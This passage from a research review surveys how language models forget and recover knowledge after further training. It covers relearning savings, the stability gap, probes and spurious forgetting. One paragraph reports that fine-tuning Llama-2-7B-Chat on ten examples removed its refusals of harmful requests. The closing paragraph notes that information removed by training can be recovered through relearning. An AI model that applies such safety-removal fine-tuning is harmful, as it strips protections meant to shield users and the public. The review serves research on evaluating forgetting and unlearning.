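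Harmon and colleagues suggest that merging fails when training has moved the weights too far. Relative to the original weights, the change was 1.8% for OpenThinker, about 20% for OpenThinker3, and 87% for Qwen2.5 Coder, whose merge with its base model they also count as a failure. Three merged pairs are too few to establish a threshold. The numbers for the Coder merge are also hard to use, because the "known before" values printed with them match models other than those named in the tables.

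### Lost answers and changed formats

A model's correct answer can be marked wrong because it is in the wrong form. Harmon and colleagues found that some coding models put the answer inside a program, or gave a number when the test required a letter. Forgetting in coding models looked much worse with a plain chat prompt than with a prompt that included worked examples. Using a second language model to extract the answers reduced the most extreme result, for Qwen2.5 Math Instruct, but left the overall pattern unchanged.

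They therefore gave base models prompts with examples and instruction-tuned models prompts without them. This helps the base models perform better, but the prompt then changes along with the weights. On MMLU, only the instruction-tuned models reasoned step by step before answering, which may explain some of the gains in mathematics after instruction tuning. Comparisons between two instruction-tuned models, such as those for s1.1, avoid this problem.

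*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that almost none of the apparent forgetting in models fine-tuned to reason in Greek was real. An apparent loss of common sense came from the answer format. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant text in a prompt can also change individual answers in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. A loss that persists when the prompt changes may still be recoverable, and Harmon and colleagues say that their score can reflect a failure to bring out knowledge the model still has.

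In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) object to measuring forgetting by accuracy alone. They found that further training also made models less robust and altered their default behaviour, and a count of right and wrong answers can miss both changes.

### Asking each question fifty times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. An answer can therefore appear lost or gained when training had no effect on it. Averaging several runs, as Harmon and colleagues do, makes the total steadier but doesn't remove these false changes, because every run contains some.

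Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions 50 times each. They compared every pair of models on three benchmarks, and counted a change on a question as reliable if it was statistically significant and the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points. All nine comparisons included both reliable gains and losses. GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on hard mathematics problems, but did reliably worse on 6% of them. These are successive commercial products, so the differences may not come from further training of the same weights.

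They then drew one answer per question from each model, as a simple before-and-after count would. Over the nine comparisons, 175 answers went from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were on questions the model had become reliably worse at answering, and 8 were on questions it had become reliably better at answering. The single answers also missed 115 of the 202 reliable losses. Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026), which Xu and Wu cite, found the same problem in smaller models, where single answers missed 42% of reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of unchanged questions.

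The measured loss also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol was reliably worse than GPT-5.5 on 15% of the mathematics problems, but reliably worse than GPT-5.4 on only 5%. So on most of the problems where Sol was reliably worse than GPT-5.5, it was not reliably worse than GPT-5.4, and many of these losses probably reversed gains that GPT-5.5 had made.

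## Forgotten or only hidden: facts that return in language models

If a language model stops giving a correct answer after further training, that alone doesn't show whether the fact is gone from its weights. Relearning savings, a measure Ebbinghaus introduced in 1885, can help determine this. If someone needs ten readings to learn a list of words and six to relearn it a month later, the savings are 40%, even if they couldn't recall a single word before relearning it. Hetherington and Seidenberg found savings in small neural networks too in 1989.

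Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, measured how savings build up over ten tasks. Each task was a yes-or-no question about a picture of coloured shapes, such as whether it contained a red object. Whenever they added a task, they drew half the training examples from it and half from all the earlier tasks, and trained the network until it reached 95% accuracy on every task. The more often the network had trained on a task, the fewer examples it needed to return to 95%, and by the last few rounds a new task hardly disturbed the first one. When they added the second task, however, the network needed more examples to relearn the first task than it had needed to learn it originally. This interference nearly vanished when the sequence mixed questions about colour, shape and texture.

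Because the network practised old tasks while learning each new one, these counts don't show how fast it forgot. Davidson and Mozer therefore copied the network before each new task and trained the copy on the new task alone. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so they converted accuracy a on an old task into memory strength m using a = 0.5 + 0.5m. They then fitted m = m₀e^(−βt), where t is the number of training batches. The decay rate β was lower for tasks the network had practised more often.

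Part of the saving on an old task probably came from general skill with these pictures rather than memory of that task, because from the third task on, the network also learned new tasks faster and faster. Separating the two requires a comparison task that the network never learned but that is just as familiar in other ways.

### Recovering answers that the retraining did not contain

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used "spurious forgetting" to mean a fall in performance without a matching loss of knowledge. They trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, giving each person's birthday, university, employer and three other attributes. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about these people, and after that about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 updates of this last stage,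 accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To see whether the facts were gone, they retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. It scored 96%, even at the end of the last stage. The retraining didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them. This is stronger evidence of memory than recovery on CTrL's recoloured digits, where the 50 new images could teach the task. But the recovery required a lot of data, since it took half of the original questions.

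Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that made it stop refusing harmful requests. Its safety score on a standard set of such requests fell from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals then raised it to about 99%. This result is harder to interpret because refusing is a simple behaviour that a model with no earlier safety training might also learn from ten examples.

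### Facts that come back without being shown

In those experiments, the model's performance returned only after it saw some old questions or similar ones. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, by Palit, Draye and colleagues, describes old answers that return while the model trains only on new facts.

One experiment used two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B, with six attributes each. The possible answers for each attribute were split at random into two halves, one for the people in A and the other for those in B. A small transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained on both groups until it recalled every answer. It then trained only on 500 new people, whose answers came from B's half.

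Recall of B hardly changed at first, but recall of A collapsed to 12% within about 50 updates, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then slowly declined to 29% after 1,200 updates. In a version that also had the feed-forward layers found in ordinary language models, recall of A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly, with no collapse or recovery.

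At the low point, the 12% model still ranked the correct answer first among group A's answers for 86% of group A's facts. For someone born in Boston, for example, it might score Boston above every other group A city but below some group B cities.

### How the new facts hide the old ones

Palit and colleagues explain the three phases with a simpler network that links a key, which stands for the person and the attribute, to an answer. Each key is

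k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e,

where μ is a component that all keys share, e is a random component specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the shared component comes from sentences such as "The hometown of [name] is [city]", which are the same for everyone apart from the names. The network turns each key into an internal representation, scales it to a fixed length (normalization), and uses the result to score the possible answers.

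Training on new facts then affects the old ones as follows:

1. Each update for a new fact also moves the representations of the old facts, in proportion to the overlap between their keys, which is about α.
2. At first the network spreads its guesses for the new people over both halves of the answers, but the correct answers are all in B's half. The corrections therefore have a common part that raises the scores of B's half, while the parts that differ from fact to fact largely cancel. If δ is the average error gradient, every old representation moves at a rate of about −αδ, in the same direction.
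3. This common shift makes the answers in A's half lose to those in B's half. It barely changes how A's facts differ from one another, so the information that identifies each answer survives.
4. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, normalization causes training to withdraw most of the shift, and many of A's answers win again.

The last step depends on scaling every representation to the same length. Suppose the part of a representation that identifies the fact has length 3 and the common shift, at right angles to it, has length 4. The total length is 5, so after scaling to length 1, the identifying part has length 0.6, whereas without the shift it would have length 1. Early in training, this reduction helps because the identifying parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers, so training enlarges the shift. Later they point to the right answers, so the reduction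 hurts and training makes the shift smaller. The old representations contain the same shift, so it shrinks in them as well.

Let s be the size of the shift and σ the length of the identifying part. Let g be how strongly the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current guesses, and m the same measure for the identifying parts. The shift grows when σg − sm is positive and shrinks when it is negative. At first g is positive and m is negative, so the shift grows. Once all the guesses are in B's half, g is close to zero, so the shift shrinks after m turns positive.

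The recovery takes time because learning individual facts is slow. With n new facts, the error on one fact affects its own representation with a weight of 1/n, while the common part of the errors affects every representation with a weight of α. In the simulations, which used 128 new facts, these weights were about 0.008 and 0.5.

Erosion has a different cause. Each old key happens to overlap slightly with particular new keys, so its representation also drifts in its own way. Nothing in training reverses this drift, and it continues after the common shift has receded.

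The pattern appears only when all the conditions hold. The simple network forgets only gradually if the keys share little structure or if the new answers come from both halves. Without normalization, recall of A collapses and never recovers.

The timing of the transformer's low point also fits this explanation. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the low point from update 34 to update 100, but in each case the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. With 125 new people instead of 500, the low point came when the model had learned 89% of the new facts, so the 36% to 44% range is not a general threshold.

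### Removing the shift

If a common shift hides the old facts, subtracting that shift should recover them. Palit and colleagues averaged the change in the transformer's answer scores over all of A's facts about an attribute, then subtracted that average. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent the lasting loss. Blocking the shift at every update of the simple network kept recall of A from collapsing, but after 5,000 updates recall was 45%, compared with 51% when the shift wasn't blocked. Replay also reduced the collapse more than the lasting loss. Mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into the training raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

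They then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, pretrained on ordinary text. The old facts were 422 real ones, such as the locations of companies' headquarters, and the model recalled 87% of them. The new facts were either about invented people, with randomly assigned employers and cities, or about real products and their manufacturers. Because the old questions varied in form, there was no single set of scores to average. Palit and colleagues instead took the change in each weight matrix since the start of fine-tuning and removed its largest component. This component was a single direction that typically made up only about 15% of the change, measured by squared size. The table shows recall with and without this edit.

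| New facts | Updates | Old facts | Old facts, edited | New facts | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size had no effect on the old facts.

Some old facts about invented people returned during training without any edit, while recall of old facts about real products kept falling. Palit and colleagues suggest that the products' names gave clues to their manufacturers, as the name of a car model can indicate the carmaker. The shared direction would then stay useful for choosing among the new answers, so training would not remove it. But the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

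The edit also lowers recall of the new facts, but it preserves more of the old ones than returning the model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning would. While learning about real products, the unedited model recalled 73% of the old facts when it recalled 34% of the new ones. An edited model with the same recall of new facts recalled 88% of the old ones. Making the edit requires a copy of the original weights, which limits its practical use.

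### Facts learned, merely seen or learned wrongly

A fact that doesn't return by itself may still be cheaper to teach a second time. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, using 576 invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". In different runs, the same fact had one of three histories:

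- Learned: the model trained on the correct fact.
- Control: the model trained on sentences about Myrorak and on sentences about zoridium, but none that linked the two.
- Wrong: the model trained on a false answer, that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

In the control history, the name, the answer and the style of sentence are all familiar, which provides the comparison missing from Davidson and Mozer's experiment. Each fact took every role in turn, so differences in difficulty between facts cancel out. All versions of the model then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, without repeating the old ones. At several points along the stream, Zhou copied the model and taught the copy the correct fact.

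Every question had eight possible answers. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct one, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Zhou measured how much the log-odds had risen after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates of relearning, averaged these gains, and compared the histories on 192 facts set aside for the final test. After 100 steps of the stream, learned facts gained 0.177 nats more than control facts. That increase would raise a probability of 50% to about 54%. The three repetitions gave 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, and all their confidence intervals excluded zero.

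Learned facts might have an advantage because the model had practised answering a question about Myrorak's element. Facts with the wrong history had the same practice but gained no more than control facts (a difference of −0.002). This makes practice an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the false answer may have interfered with relearning and cancelled any benefit from practice.

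Zhou also converted the advantage into training updates. Learned facts reached a probability of 90% about 0.69 updates sooner than control facts. Facts the model had never seen took just under four updates, so the saving is about 18% of the updates needed to teach a new fact. This figure is less precise than the gain in log-odds, because the never-seen facts were a separate set and Zhou had to estimate fractions of an update from tests at whole numbers. Unlike that gain, it also doesn't correct for where each history started, so any knowledge the model still showed before relearning counts towards the saving.

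Forgetting was only partial. After 100 steps, the log-odds of learned facts were still 0.38 to 0.43 nats higher than those of control facts. A harsher training stream reduced this difference to 0.09 but damaged the model too badly for a meaningful comparison. The relearning savings remained positive after each of two statistical adjustments for the remaining difference. Both adjustments need enough learned and control facts with similar starting levels, and one of them may require extrapolating to cases with no remaining advantage.

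Measuring gains from each history's own starting point also has a drawback, because it makes a perfectly remembered fact look like a disadvantage. Before the stream began, the savings were −4.89 nats because learned facts were already near their maximum and could barely improve. The measure only makes sense after the model has forgotten enough that both histories have room to improve.

The evidence comes from one small model and invented facts, with three training runs per history. The effect may be larger or smaller in other models, or for facts learned in pretraining.

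### Low points that sparse tests miss

The apparent depth of forgetting in Zhou's experiment depended on how often the model was tested. With widely spaced checkpoints, the advantage of learned over control facts seemed to reach its minimum of 1.1 to 1.5 nats at step 250. With closely spaced checkpoints, the minimum was about 0.4 nats, between steps 75 and 125, and by step 250 the model had regained much of the advantage without further training on the old facts. The sparse tests missed this drop and recovery, so they overstated the lowest advantage about threefold.

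Relearning savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250 despite this fall and rise, so how well the model answered at a given step was a poor guide to how quickly it would relearn.

This kind of temporary drop is called the stability gap. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found it in experience replay, GEM, EWC and other methods meant to prevent forgetting. Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply when a new task began, then partly recovered. They propose recording the model's lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any time since it learned that task, and averaging these minimums.

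On a stream of 100 photograph classes in 20 tasks, a model trained with replay finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%. Its average minimum accuracy was 3.6% when tested every 1,000 updates and 0.5% when tested after every update. The model had therefore lost almost every earlier task completely at some point, though it later regained part of the loss. On rotated digits, increasing the angle between consecutive tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 points, but it lowered average minimum accuracy by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

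Replay fails to prevent the drop because it starts correcting too late. When a new task arrives, the network makes few errors on its stored examples, so they produce almost no gradient. The first updates therefore come almost entirely from the new task, and replay starts to correct the weights only after errors on the old examples have risen. EWC has the same weakness. Its penalty has zero slope while the weights are still at their old values, so it doesn't affect the first update.

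Storing more examples may not solve this. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports a severe drop even when replay almost perfectly approximates training on all tasks together. It suggests that preventing the drop would take less computation than relearning afterwards.

An accuracy matrix with one row per completed task does not record such a drop. Poole and colleagues' worst transfer would show it, because that measure uses the lowest return during training. The recovery in Palit and colleagues' experiments looks similar on a graph but has a different cause, since a model trained with replay relearns from old examples and theirs had none.

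### What linear probes add

Linear probes can show that a network still carries information about a task it now fails, as Davari and colleagues found with photographs. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argue that a small fall in probe accuracy can still be a nearly complete loss of what the network learned from that task. They define relative forgetting as

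(accuracy just after learning − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after learning − accuracy just before learning).

Suppose a network's ordinary accuracy on a five-class task is 20% before training on the task, 80% just after and 22% later, while probe accuracy at the same three points is 60%, 72% and 61%. Probe accuracy falls by only 11 points, compared with 58 for the ordinary outputs. But training had raised probe accuracy by only 12 points, so relative forgetting (the loss divided by the gain) is 0.92 for the probe and 0.97 for the outputs. The probe's final 61% mostly reflects features the network had before it trained on the task.

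In experiments with 19 tasks trained in sequence, Hess and colleagues found this pattern for all but the first few tasks. Probes seemed to show lasting memory of those early tasks, so the researchers trained a second network on the same sequence with the task in question left out. After enough later tasks, probe accuracy on the omitted task was almost as high in this network as in the one that had learned it. The apparent memory could therefore have come from training on the other tasks. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reproduced the basic result on CIFAR-100, where probe accuracy on the fifth task soon fell back to where it had been before the network trained on that task.

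*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* responds to this criticism by also resetting the output layer and measuring how much performance returns. That test alone cannot distinguish memory of the task from features learned elsewhere, so it needs a comparison with a network that was never trained on the task. Invented facts largely avoid this problem because other facts in the stream can teach a model how such questions work, but not specific answers, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium.

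Relearning can also help locate surviving information. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models switched from one language to another and later returned to the first. To find which layers helped these models relearn faster, the experimenters swapped groups of layers between them and models of the second language, then measured relearning speed again.

The newest evidence tracks changes in a model's output separately from changes inside it over time. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand into several interchangeable sequences, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these expansions. In one setting, the text kept half of the expansions, and the share of the omitted ones in the model's output quickly fell from a half to nearly zero.

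When a deleted expansion appeared in the input, however, the model still represented it almost the same way as a permitted expansion with the same meaning, and could still use it to predict what came next. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. The outputs changed after a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the representations changed after a time proportional to 1/η².

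Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. Their results agree with Palit and colleagues' distinction between a fast loss of access and a slow loss of the information itself. But in the grammar experiments, the deleted expansions never returned to the output, so surviving information doesn't guarantee recovery.

### Whether hidden knowledge counts as retention

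Someone using a language model sees only its answers. From the user's point of view, a fact that the model never produces is forgotten, even if a probe can still find it in the model.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, including one about a metal that melts when it is cooled. When they trained each fact by repeating the same statement, the model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly at the end. In 54 cases it failed every question about a fact, yet the log-probability of the sentence stating that fact was still higher than before the model learned it, with a median of 69% of the original increase remaining.

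Log-probability is also a less specific measure than Zhou's comparison of eight answers, because training a model on similar sentences can make a sentence more probable.

The objection is correct if retention is measured by performance, because a model that fails every question about a fact has not retained it. But one failed question doesn't show this, because a different prompt may bring out the answer. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) makes this distinction by testing whether a fine-tuned model can still recognize facts that it no longer produces when asked.

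Hidden knowledge matters more to a developer who will train the model again. Zheng and colleagues restored thousands of answers by retraining on other questions, which would be impossible if the facts were gone. The saving Zhou found, less than one update per fact, is much less useful in practice. A developer may also be able to prevent the loss. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, the model answered 46% of questions about earlier facts when every fact came with 24 varied examples. In a further test, using varied examples for later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 points, while using them for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect.

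When training is meant to remove private or dangerous information, a model's failure to answer questions about it is weak evidence that the training worked. Zhou, and Luo and colleagues, both warn that suppressing an output doesn't show that the information is gone. Anyone who can retrain the weights may be able to recover it, so a test of deletion has to include attempts at relearning and a comparison with a model that never had the information.
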